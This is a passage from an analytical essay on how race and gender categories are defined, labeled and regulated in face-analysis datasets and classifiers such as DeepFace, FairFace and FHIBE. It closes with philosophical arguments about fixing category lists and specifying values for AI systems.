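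The Act excludes most open-source software from its rules, but not systems that fall under the bans, so being free does not automatically exempt DeepFace. Whether a general library that includes a race model counts as such a system is untested. DeepFace's other functions, such as matching two photographs of the same person, have nothing to do with race, so regulators would more likely pursue a company that used the race output than the developer who published the library.

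### Race, ethnic origin and the high-risk rules

Besides the systems it bans, the AI Act has a category of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but carry duties such as bias testing and human oversight. It includes systems that infer sensitive characteristics from biometric data, if the ban doesn't cover them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) determine which systems these are by starting from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lists "racial or ethnic origin" as sensitive data. The ban mentions race but not ethnic origin, so the draft concludes that inferring ethnic origin is high-risk but legal. One of its examples is an airport camera system that sorts passengers by inferred ethnic origin.

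This makes a system's legality depend on a distinction between race and ethnicity that face datasets don't draw consistently, as UTKFace's codes and FairFace's Latino label show. If a company renamed DeepFace's "dominant_race" field "dominant_ethnicity", the six labels and the model's weights would stay the same. A court seems unlikely to accept that the new name made a banned system legal, but the draft doesn't explain how to tell a banned system from a legal one.

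Gender falls outside both sets of rules because the GDPR doesn't list it as sensitive data. Under the draft, for example, software that guesses customers' gender from their typing to personalize advertisements is not high-risk. A shop could use DeepFace's gender model for the same purpose without having to meet the high-risk duties, despite the model's error rate for Black women. A system that makes decisions in a listed field, such as hiring, can still be high-risk.

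Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines won't be binding, although regulators will probably treat them as a benchmark. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date for most of these systems to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. That gives companies a reason to leave an old model and its list of categories unchanged.

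### Sensitive data for finding bias

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus kept the ban on inferring race but made it easier to use race data that a company obtains in other ways.

Under the original Act, only companies that supply high-risk systems could process sensitive data to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, extends this permission to companies that use these systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI systems. It doesn't require any of these additional companies to check for bias.

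A company that uses sensitive data to correct bias must record why other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It can't share the sensitive data with anyone, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. While the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers to limit the permission to what is strictly necessary, as the National Law Review (2026) reported. These conditions protect people's privacy, but they make an audit hard to repeat. A researcher who thinks the company merged too many groups can't obtain the original answers, and the company may no longer have them.

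### New York's hiring audits

New York City goes further and requires employers to compare results by race. Under its Local Law 144, they can't use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 percent of White applicants, the most selected group, and 40 percent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.8.

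The groups come from a federal form on which employers report the race and sex of their staff. In 2023 the form had seven race categories: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and two or more races. An audit that uses these categories can't show whether a tool rejects Middle Eastern applicants more often. According to Holistic AI, which sells these audits, the required sex categories are male and female, and "Other" is optional.

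The city also restricts where the data can come from. According to Gibson Dunn's *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law*, employers may not infer an applicant's race, although they may identify it by observation for the federal form, so they can't use BISG or a face classifier to fill in missing answers. This keeps wrong guesses out of the audit but also leaves out everyone who doesn't answer. Suppose that 200 Black people apply and only 100 of them state their race. If the tool selects 50 of those 100 and 20 of the other 100, the audit will report a selection rate of 50 percent, when the true rate is 35 percent. If the rate for White applicants is also 50 percent, the audit will find no gap.

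The EU's rules create a similar difficulty. Suppliers of high-risk hiring systems will have to check for bias, but they can't do so by running a race classifier on applicants' photographs unless the exception for labeling datasets applies.

### Lending rules in the United States

In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalized a rule that ends its use of disparate impact, meaning statistical evidence that a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it. The rule applies to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Its effective date was 21 July, but courts may not accept the agency's reading of the law, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate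 Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes.

Researchers can still estimate gaps with BISG, but the change gives the CFPB, which used it against Ally, much less reason to do so. Critics such as the National Consumer Law Center, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), expect the rule to severely weaken the CFPB's fair lending enforcement. The CFPB is now less likely to act against a lender whose prices differ by race unless it can prove intent, even if the difference is measured accurately.

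## Alternatives to one fixed race label per person

An auditor who may legally sort people into groups still has to decide what to record about each person. A single race label is one option, and skin tone is a common substitute.

### Rating skin tone by eye

The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to ultraviolet light. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), it originally described how mostly white populations respond to the sun. Annotators can't see from a photograph whether someone burns easily, so they judge by color. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), which introduced Meta's Casual Conversations videos, used the scale because it was common, but cited research that called it unreliable and a poor descriptor of skin tone.

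The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the newer, ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale to cover darker skin better and to keep tone separate from race. But annotators may disagree about what to rate. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that photographers tended to rate the skin as it looked in the picture, which is more useful for testing a camera. Some dermatologists instead tried to estimate the color of skin unexposed to the sun, which is more useful for describing a person. The study treated Monk's own ratings as correct, so annotators' scores measured their agreement with him.

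*Skin Deep* (2023) found that the order of a skin tone scale's shades on the screen could change how uncertain annotators felt. It also suggests that annotators may agree less when they rate patches of skin without a face. If so, they may be using facial features to judge color, and their ratings could include some of the racial guesses that the scale is meant to avoid.

### Measuring skin color by computer

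A program can instead find the skin in a photograph, average its color, and express the result as three numbers: lightness (*L*), a green-to-red value (*a*) and a blue-to-yellow value (*b*). The Individual Typology Angle (ITA), which FairFace's makers used, combines two of them. *True to Tone?* (2026), a study of how well virtual humans match real people's skin, gives the formula in degrees:

ITA = arctan[(*L* − 50) / *b*] × 180/π.

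Higher angles mean lighter skin. The standard boundaries between the six classes are 55°, 41°, 28°, 10° and −30°, with Class I the lightest. Another measure, the hue angle, is arctan(*b*/*a*), where 0° is red and 90° is yellow. The table shows three invented measurements.

| Photograph | *L* | *a* | *b* | ITA | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 65 | 10 | 15 | 45° (Class II) | 56° |
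| First person, dimmer light | 57 | 10 | 15 | 25° (Class IV) | 56° |
| Second person, redder skin | 65 | 15 | 15 | 45° (Class II) | 45° |

Dimmer light can move a person two classes darker on the individual typology angle (ITA). Someone with visibly redder skin can also get the same ITA as another person, because the formula leaves out redness (*a*). *TrustSkin* (2025) criticizes the ITA for both weaknesses and uses a second method alongside it, based on lightness and hue. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) also recommends measuring lightness and hue, and reports that doing so revealed previously invisible biases in datasets and models.

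Measuring hue as well as lightness describes skin tone more fully, but the lightness value still depends on the lighting and the camera. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. A computed value can also be hard for outsiders to check. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025), for example, treats skin tone as continuous but extracts it from photographs with a proprietary model.

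### When skin tone is the right measure

Kärkkäinen and Joo objected that lighting changes skin color and that East Asian and White faces overlap in ITA. The overlap matters if color is a stand-in for race, but some failures depend on skin tone itself. A camera that underexposes dark skin will do so for a dark-skinned Tamil as well as a dark-skinned Nigerian, but it may expose a light-skinned Black American correctly. For such failures, apparent color in the photograph, including the effect of the lighting, is the right thing to measure.

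Benthall and Haynes cite studies showing that schools and the criminal justice system treat lighter-skinned Black people more favorably than darker-skinned ones. An audit that only counts faces labeled Black would miss an image generator's tendency to produce lighter-skinned Black faces. Mucher and colleagues measured lightness as well as race, and found that the average lightness of faces labeled Black was 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's images, 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's. Lighting probably explains little of this difference, because every prompt asked for a plain ID-style portrait.

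A gap between skin tone groups can have a cause other than skin tone. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) tested speech recognition on the Casual Conversations dataset and found significant differences in word errors between skin tone groups. Skin color isn't audible, so the labels must have been correlated with something else that affected recognition, perhaps dialect or recording conditions. An auditor with only these labels could detect the problem but wouldn't know what to fix.

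### Asking people about themselves

Casual Conversations also includes information that participants gave about themselves. So does the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues built at Sony AI and describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). The table compares FHIBE with both versions of Casual Conversations.

| | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
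|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Material | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| Location | Five US cities | Seven countries | 81 countries and areas |
| Self-reported | Age, gender | Age, gender, language, disability, location | Age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and many others |
| Skin tone | Annotators, Fitzpatrick | Annotators, Fitzpatrick and Monk | Self-reported, six types |

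Neither version of Casual Conversations has race labels, so an auditor can't use either one to measure the error rate for Middle Eastern people. FHIBE records ancestry instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. Participants could choose one or more of 20 subregions in five world regions. The researchers count someone with a Korean mother and a Nigerian father in the results for both groups.

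This is better than forcing a choice, but it creates a problem with broad answers. If someone picks only "Africa", Xiang and colleagues count that person in every African subregion. Suppose a model is always right about 80 people who chose Western Africa and always wrong about 20 who chose only "Africa". Western Africa's error rate would be 20 percent, even though the model made no mistakes about the people who chose it.

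Xiang and colleagues found larger performance gaps when they grouped people by both skin tone and ancestry than when they used either alone. Splitting people into more groups tends to produce more extreme results by chance, but they compared only groups of at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons. Their result is a good reason to record both skin tone and ancestry.

The researchers also found that detailed labels could explain a gap in performance between groups. Person detectors did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET, an older benchmark. In FHIBE images where most of the body was visible, the researchers found no significant difference by skin tone. Face recognition was less accurate for people with the pronouns "she/her/hers", which the researchers traced to more varied hairstyles. A developer who knows this can address variation in hairstyles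 instead of just collecting more pictures of this group.

FHIBE is too small for many finer comparisons. Dividing it by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine images or fewer. Only 4.2 percent of the photographs, about 430, come from Latin America and the Caribbean.

Cost is the main obstacle to making the dataset larger. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, of which 10,318 were usable, and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal work and the data platform. Together, these costs come to roughly $74 per published image, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it. At the same purchase price and rejection rate, the images for a dataset as large as FairFace would cost about $3.2 million.

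Self-reports can also be false. Vendors offered more money for people from hard-to-find groups, which gave some applicants a reason to misrepresent themselves or send in someone else's pictures. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. They checked 400 of the remaining people by hand and found pictures of 14 of them online. Nobody checked the ancestry answers against the faces, and rightly so, since that would have brought back the observer's judgement the project was trying to avoid.

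### Storing the annotators' answers as shares

Self-reports don't show how strangers see someone, so researchers who study discrimination will still need annotators. The simplest way to keep more of the annotators' answers than a majority vote does is to store each label's share of them, known as a soft label. If two workers call a face Latino and one calls it White, the soft label is two-thirds Latino and one-third White.

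*Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) compares this method with three others. For race, plain shares seem the safest of the four. One of the other three puts the vote counts through a softmax, which gives every label some probability. With FairFace's seven labels, the same face would be labeled 49 percent Latino, 18 percent White and 33 percent divided among five races that no worker chose. The remaining two estimate how reliable each annotator is and assume that every item has one correct answer, so a worker in Japan who classifies faces differently from a mostly American group could lose influence for being outnumbered.

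Annotators can also state their own doubts. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), each annotator can divide 100 percent among the labels, and the researchers average the percentages. The average is the same whether two annotators are each evenly split between Latino and White, or one is sure of Latino and the other is sure of White. To preserve that difference, a dataset has to include the individual answers too. FHIBE includes them where several annotators judged the same thing, and links them to whatever the annotators disclosed about themselves.

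Training on shares needs only a small change. If *p*ₖ is label *k*'s share of the answers and *q*ₖ is the probability that the model gives it, the loss for one face is

−Σₖ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of annotators who chose each label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes how to train toward the same target with ordinary training code, by drawing one annotator's vote as the label each time the face comes up in training. On average, this adjusts the model in the same way as training on the full shares. Serengil would have needed FairFace's individual votes to train DeepFace's race model this way, and they aren't public.

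### How shares change an error rate

An auditor can use the share of annotators who chose each label without retraining a model. Suppose three annotators have labeled each face in a test set, and the auditor wants a gender classifier's error rate for Middle Eastern faces. Suppose also that the classifier makes more mistakes on faces that fewer annotators call Middle Eastern.

| Annotators who chose "Middle Eastern" | Faces | Errors | Weight per face | Weighted faces | Weighted errors |
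|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 of 3 | 60 | 9 | 2/3 | 40 | 6 |
| 1 of 3 | 90 | 27 | 1/3 | 30 | 9 |

With majority labels, only the first two rows count, so the error rate is 14 out of 160, or 8.8 percent. With shares, it is 20 out of 170, or 11.8 percent. The majority rule leaves out the 90 faces that the classifier performed worst on.

The result could also be reversed. If the classifier had made no mistakes on those 90 faces, the weighted rate would be 11 out of 170, or 6.5 percent. Neither method gives the error rate for people who consider themselves Middle Eastern. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that when race is estimated, either calculation can overestimate or underestimate the true gap between groups. An auditor could report both figures and treat a large difference as a sign that the result depends on the ambiguous faces.

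### Several labels, or none

Recording the share of annotators who chose each label works badly for people who belong to two categories. Half of the annotators might call an Afro-Latina woman Black and the other half Latina, even if all of them would have ticked both. Her shares would look the same as those of someone whom annotators found hard to place. Letting each annotator choose several labels separates the two cases, though the group totals will then add up to more than the number of people.

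An "unsure" option is useful only if researchers keep the faces marked that way. When Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with older datasets, they left out faces that annotators had marked "unsure" for gender or skin tone in one dataset, and for gender, age or skin tone in another. Leaving these faces out is common and makes the groups cleaner, but it removes people on whom software may make more errors. Researchers could instead report a separate error rate for the "unsure" faces, which would add one line to a table.

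An annotator may also choose "unsure" either because a face is too blurry to judge or because no label suits the person, such as a Samoan man whose face is clearly visible. A better photograph would help only in the first case, so the form should offer "can't tell" and "none of these" as separate answers.

### Finding segregated groups without race labels

Benthall and Haynes propose leaving out racial categories altogether. In their view, these categories persist because society segregates people into different places by race and then gives them unequal opportunities. They want software to find the segregated groups in the data, so that designers can treat those groups fairly without labeling anyone by race.

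One method starts with yes-or-no facts about each person's appearance, social class and national origin. A program adds these up for each neighborhood and finds the first principal component, which is the combination of features that varies most between neighborhoods. It then gives each person a score on that combination and splits people into groups at a cutoff.

Take two invented neighborhoods and three features.

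| Feature | First neighborhood | Second neighborhood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 80% | 20% | 0.83 |
| Low income | 70% | 30% | 0.55 |
| Born abroad | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The weights are proportional to the differences between the neighborhoods. A poor person with darker skin scores 1.38, a better-off person with darker skin 0.83, and a poor person with lighter skin 0.55. A cutoff of 0.7 puts everyone with darker skin in one group, while a cutoff of 1 leaves out those who are better off. The method doesn't need a list of races, but someone still has to choose the features and the cutoff, which determine who is in the group.

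The method could reveal a segregated group that no census recognizes, which Benthall and Haynes count as an advantage. They had not built or tested the method when they published the proposal. They suggest checking whether the resulting groups match recorded race, but that check requires the labels the method was meant to replace. They also suggest a version for social networks, which would look for features that separate circles of friends rather than neighborhoods.

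### Why Hanna and colleagues would keep race

Hanna and colleagues share the concern about treating racial categories as natural, and they like that the proposal ties its measure to a specific inequality. But they call it "a grave error" to replace race with race-like groups, because people sort each other by race and that sorting has consequences whether or not a dataset records it. They also argue that groups based on housing may be of little use for studying courts, schools or employment, and that people will interpret the new groups as races anyway, as many customers do with the results of genetic ancestry tests.

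The first objection is the strongest. An employer who rejects applicants he sees as Black doesn't know how they score on a principal component. If the program splits those applicants evenly between two groups, an audit could miss the discrimination entirely. Benthall and Haynes's method seems better suited to decisions about places, such as where a city should open clinics, because segregation is itself the problem there.

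Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep using race but to measure it in more than one way. They adapt a list of dimensions of race from the sociologist Wendy Roth. The last column of the table gives the answers for an invented woman whose parents came from Lebanon.

| Dimension | How to measure it | Suitable for studying | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question | Voting, attitudes | Lebanese |
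| Self-classification | Form with fixed options | Population change, disease rates | White |
| Observed race, from appearance | A stranger's first impression | Racial profiling | Latina |
| Observed race, from interaction | Judgement after hearing her name or accent | Workplace and housing discrimination | Middle Eastern |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination | White |
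| Phenotype | Skin color, hair and facial features | Discrimination, income gaps | Olive skin, dark curly hair |

None of these answers is a mistake. A face classifier can at best estimate appearance-based observed race and phenotype, so its label is relevant to a study of airport searches but is weak evidence of how she votes. FHIBE has the opposite limitation, because it records her own account rather than what a stranger would assume.

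Measuring several dimensions of race takes more work, and some datasets can't support it. For example, nobody can now add racial identity or reflected race to FairFace, because its makers never contacted the people in the photographs. Hanna and colleagues accept categories based on visible features for image datasets, as long as researchers don't equate them with race. They also warn against measuring facial proportions too enthusiastically, because of the history of claims that faces reveal character.

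Hanna and colleagues cite research finding that people describe their own race differently after events such as unemployment or prison, though Benthall and Haynes note that critics attribute this to measurement error. Benthall and Haynes recommend recording who assigned each race label, when, and under what circumstances. This is worth doing whichever side is right, because without a date nobody can tell a real change from a clerical mistake.

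### Documenting who is in each category

Developers use Mickel's CIRCSheets to record similar information about a whole dataset or model. They state which racial categories they used and why, who assigned people to those categories, and how they treated people with more than one race. They also describe the country or setting the categories come from, and their own and the annotators' backgrounds. Mickel imagines a dataset meant for the United States, South Africa and Australia, whose developers use "Black" in its Australian sense, to mean Aboriginal people. An American who used the dataset without knowing this would draw conclusions about the wrong population.

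Mickel trained six models on COMPAS data with different mixes of racial groups to show that the makeup of a category matters. For example, one "non-White" group contained only Hispanic defendants, while another also included those labeled "Other". Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4 and 68.0 percent, but the share of Hispanic reoffenders the models correctly flagged ranged from 35.6 to 46.7 percent.

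The published percentages fit a test group of 102 Hispanic defendants, 45 of whom reoffended. If that was the group, the highest and lowest results in that range differ by only five people. The experiment shows how a stable overall figure can hide changes within a group, but it can't show how large such effects usually are.

Mickel also filled in a sheet for COMPAS, and many of the answers were "unknown" or "unclear". The county had not explained its categories, and an outsider couldn't reconstruct its reasons for choosing them years later. A sheet for DeepFace would have similar gaps. It could include the facts that online workers assigned the original labels and that Serengil merged the two Asian groups, but not definitions of the groups, because FairFace doesn't provide any.

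The sheets therefore work best when the original developers complete them. Mickel consulted scholars of race and sociology about the questions but doesn't report a trial with software developers, and warns that the sheets will be less useful if people treat them as one more checklist. Still, a sheet is the easiest option for an existing library. Serengil could publish one for DeepFace now, with the gaps marked, without breaking anyone's code.

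### Which alternatives still need a list

Measuring skin color on a continuous scale comes closest to removing categories. An auditor can report, for example, that a system's error rate rises from 4 percent at a lightness of 65 to 12 percent at 35 without deciding where "dark" begins. Researchers often divide the scale into classes anyway, which *TrustSkin* calls a pragmatic choice. This creates another fixed list of categories, based on color instead of race.

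Benthall and Haynes replace a fixed list of groups with one that changes with the data. That suits a city whose neighborhoods are changing, but it makes comparisons over time difficult. If a group's unemployment rate falls from 12 to 9 percent after the program redraws the groups, the reason may be that the group now contains different people.

Self-reporting lets people choose their own labels, usually from a list written by someone else. FHIBE also accepted free-text answers, but Xiang and colleagues coded them as "Not Listed" and withheld the wording for privacy reasons. Everyone who rejected the listed options therefore ends up in a residual category much like UTKFace's "Others", except that FHIBE's participants placed themselves in it.

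Shares and multiple labels let a person belong to more than one category, but the list of categories stays the same. If FairFace had published its annotators' votes, a Samoan man's face might be labeled two-thirds Southeast Asian and one-third Latino. This would be more informative than a single label but would still be wrong about where he is from.

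## What fixed categories imply for specifying values in AI systems

Nearly every alternative to a single race label still needs a list, and with packaged software one developer usually writes it for everybody. The argument that this is a mistake has three steps:

1. Which categories are right depends on what someone wants to do with them, and people disagree about the answer.
2. The developer of a library has to fix one list before knowing what its users will do.
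3. So the developer decides, for every user, a question whose right answer varies between users.

A similar argument applies to value specification, which means stating what an AI system should aim for or respect in a form developers can use to train or test it. A company that trains a chatbot to avoid "harmful" replies has to decide what counts as harm before it knows who will use the chatbot and why.

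### What the categories are for

In *Gender and Race*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2000) separates three ways of asking what race is. One is to ask what people mean by the word, and another is to investigate which group, natural or social, it refers to. Haslanger takes the third, which is to ask what people need the concept for and then look for the definition that best serves that purpose.

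Her purpose is to fight injustice, so she defines gender by social position. Roughly, women are the people a society subordinates in a hierarchy marked by sexual difference, and men are the people it privileges. Someone can therefore be a woman in this sense without having a female body.

Haslanger accepts that other concerns call for other definitions. A clinic sending cervical screening reminders needs to know who has a cervix. Researchers studying promotions need to know whom managers treat as women, and an airline that wants to address passengers politely needs to know what they call themselves. If each recorded this information in a "gender" column, the three columns would differ for some people. A classifier trained on UTKFace's 0 and 1 gender labels could at best approximate the researchers' column.

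Other philosophers disagree with Haslanger about what race is. Haslanger (2013) lists the views that race is partly biological, that it is neither biological nor social, and that race and gender aren't hierarchies. If race were a biological kind, purposes would matter less, just as our purposes don't change which metals are gold. But an auditor who suspects landlords of turning away people they take to be Middle Eastern would still need to know whom the landlords see that way, and biology wouldn't tell her.

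A category can suit its purpose and still be wrong to use. Chinese police who wanted to pick out Uyghurs needed a Uyghur category. Haslanger limits her question to legitimate purposes, and adds that anyone who redefines a word like "race" has to consider whether the goals are acceptable and what effects the change will have. Asking for categories that fit their purpose is therefore not enough, because someone also has to defend the purpose.

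### How deep the disagreement goes

Some disagreements may continue even after a purpose is stated. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people can dispute the proper use of certain concepts forever, with respectable arguments on every side. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. The table applies his seven conditions to the word "fair" and to one race label.

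| Condition | "Fair" | "Middle Eastern" |
|---|---|---|
| It credits something with a valued achievement | Yes | No |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as procedures and outcomes | Several parts (ancestry, appearance, identity), but no achievement |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
| Its use can change in unforeseeable ways | Yes | Yes |
| Users know that others contest their use | Often | Sometimes |
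| All uses go back to a shared model | Arguably, a tradition of ideas about justice | No |
| Competition between uses plausibly improves it | Plausible | Unclear |

The race label doesn't meet the condition about valued achievement, which Gallie thought necessary. He argued that people who are only describing facts have no reason beyond evidence or method to insist on one classification over another. If so, disputes about race labels should fade once everyone has stated a purpose. They often don't, probably because the labels carry status. For example, Bhagat Singh Thind was seeking citizenship, not making a point about anthropology, when he argued in 1923 that he was white.

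In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call race, gender and fairness "essentially contested". They mean that people understand each concept in several ways, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. That is clearly true of race. Gallie meant something stronger by the term, and his claim fits "fair" and "harmful" much better than it fits "Latino".

The dispute over COMPAS shows the stronger kind of disagreement. After ProPublica reported that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White defendants, its maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true at once, as an invented example shows.

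| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labeled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffend after a high-risk label | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Labeled high risk among those who don't reoffend | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to get it in the first group as in the second. Collecting better data won't settle which of these facts matters more. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate such choices openly as choices about values. When experts present them as mathematics, the people affected have more trouble joining the debate.

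### Measurement rests on assumptions

Jacobs and Wallach borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct (an abstract idea such as socioeconomic status) and its operationalisation (a measurable stand-in such as income). Even measuring height involves assumptions about shoes and hair. An accurate measurement can also be the wrong one to use. For example, a designer who sets a kitchen counter by someone's standing height may put it out of reach if that person uses a wheelchair.

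They propose testing such assumptions before anyone relies on the results. A reliable measure gives similar answers for similar inputs at different times. They list seven aspects of validity, including whether the measure captures the whole concept, whether it agrees with established measures, and what happens when people use it.

Agreement with other measures is worth little if nobody has validated them, as with FairFace's and DeepFace's classifiers, which share the same training labels.

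The test of consequences is the most demanding. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that nobody should use a measurement where doing so would compromise values that people want to uphold. A perfectly accurate race classifier could still fail this test in a letting agency. They prefer self-reported race and gender, and warn that inferring either is likely to do harm despite good intentions. Their position seems too strict for a study like Airbnb's, which depends on how hosts perceive their guests.

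### Fixing the list before the uses are known

Developers do not always have to fix one list of categories. A conventional classifier needs a fixed set of outputs, but a vision-language model takes its categories from the prompt, and Fairlearn's loader for the Adult data leaves the grouping to the user. Developers also know something about how people will use their work. Anyone who writes a fairness toolkit, for example, knows that its users will compare groups.

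A developer could also include every distinction that anyone might need and let users merge the labels. This works for any user who can build the groups she needs by combining groups on the list. But the list grows quickly, since ten unrelated yes-or-no distinctions produce 1,024 groups. If FairFace's 108,501 faces were spread evenly over these groups, each would have about 106, and in practice many would have none.

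Ascribed race doesn't become self-reported race, however detailed the categories are. Splitting "looks Latino" into "looks Mexican" and "looks Peruvian" doesn't reveal what the people in the photographs call themselves. A longer list of categories can settle where the boundaries lie, but not who should decide which category a person belongs in.

The right list of categories may also change after release. Ian Hacking's *Kinds of People* (2006) uses the term "looping effect" for cases where classifying people changes them, so that the classification no longer fits. For example, a few psychiatrists began diagnosing multiple personality around 1970. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and the new symptoms became part of the standard diagnosis. Laimann's *Capricious Kinds* divides the process into two phases, in which people first react to a classification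 and their changes can then make it obsolete.

Hacking stresses that names alone don't change the people they describe. Institutions, experts and the knowledge they spread also play a part. A census has all of these, and people see its categories when they fill in the form. The people DeepFace labels usually never find out, so they can't react. The looping effect is a good reason to expect census categories to shift, but a much weaker reason to think DeepFace changes how anyone lives. DeepFace's list of categories can still become outdated if people start describing themselves differently.

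### The case for a fixed list

Without a fixed list of categories, comparisons over time can mislead. Suppose a survey's White category contains 95 people who earn $60,000 on average and five Middle Eastern people who earn $40,000, for an overall average of $59,000. If the survey gives Middle Eastern people their own category the next year and nobody's pay has changed, the White average rises to $60,000. The gap with a group that averages $50,000 then grows from $9,000 to $10,000.

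Fixing the list in advance also makes companies easier to hold to account. Suppose a company can choose among five defensible groupings, and each has a 30 percent chance of showing no gap. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one showed no gap would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Real groupings overlap, so the chance would be lower, but the company would still have a choice of results. New York's hiring audits avoid this by taking their categories from a federal form.

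Discrimination is hard to detect without a shared list of demographic categories. One applicant rarely knows why she was rejected, but a pattern across 500 applicants is evidence of discrimination. Haslanger wants concepts of race and gender, above all, to help identify and explain persistent inequalities. Hanna and colleagues also want researchers to keep measuring race.

A list of categories can be useful without reflecting natural divisions. In his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, Hacking describes how the World Health Organization defined obesity in 1998 as a body mass index above 30. Nothing special happens to a body at 30, but a shared cutoff lets doctors compare countries. Hacking also defends bureaucratic categories that help schools find children with developmental problems and get them support. He adds that the criteria then influence what it means to be autistic,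 so a useful convention can still affect the people it sorts.

Gallie gives some support to fixing a list. He thought continued rivalry between uses of a concept was justified only if it plausibly helped the activity they were all arguing about, and that it might instead hinder that activity or do too much harm. If the company and the rejected applicants each insisted on their own categories, an audit might never reach a result.

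Together these are strong reasons for a common list, especially one that an accountable body adopts for a known use. The federal standard comes fairly close to this, since OMB tested options, took comments and published its reasons. DeepFace's six labels also make results comparable, but Serengil never proposed them as a standard, and users can't look up who belongs in each group the way they can look up the definition of a body mass index of 30.

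### Why users can't simply choose other labels

A programmer who dislikes DeepFace's labels can merge them, install another library or train a new model. For tools whose categories are only a setting or part of a prompt, these options fully answer the complaint that the developer chooses the categories for everyone.

It works less well for face classifiers, because users can't split merged labels without relabeling the photographs. A large company could afford to do this far more easily than a graduate student could, and many people who accept a library's defaults never consider whether to change them.

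More importantly, the user is classifying a photograph of someone else. If a landlord screens applicants with a race classifier, he picks the library and they have no say. Giving him ten lists of racial categories to choose from doesn't help the applicants, and may help him find one that suits him.

The developer of a packaged classifier decides which distinctions are easy to make and which result people get by default. The developer doesn't decide for everyone, but still has a lot of influence, exercised in this case through the four lines of code that merged FairFace's two Asian groups.

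### Choosing values when people disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel considers the same kind of problem for AI in general. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else, and building it into powerful AI would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel therefore discusses three possible ways to choose principles fairly.

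One approach is to find principles that people already support for different reasons, such as human rights. Gabriel thinks this is promising but warns that shared words may be "placeholders" for disagreement. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found that they converged on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but with different interpretations. A civil rights group and a bank could likewise agree to test loans for racial fairness but disagree about whether Middle Eastern applicants count as White, leaving the programmer to decide if nobody else does.

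The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing rules without knowing who they would be. People choosing demographic categories this way would probably want audits of face recognition to include a Pacific Islander category, in case they turned out to be Samoan. They would also want police cameras to have no Uyghur category, in case they turned out to be Uyghur. The thought experiment therefore supports using different lists of categories for different uses.

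The remaining option is to add up people's preferences, for example by voting. Gabriel points out that no voting rule satisfies every reasonable requirement. Suppose three equally large groups rank a long list of races, a short list and no list at all.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Long | Short | None |
| Researchers with old data | Short | None | Long |
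| Privacy advocates | None | Long | Short |

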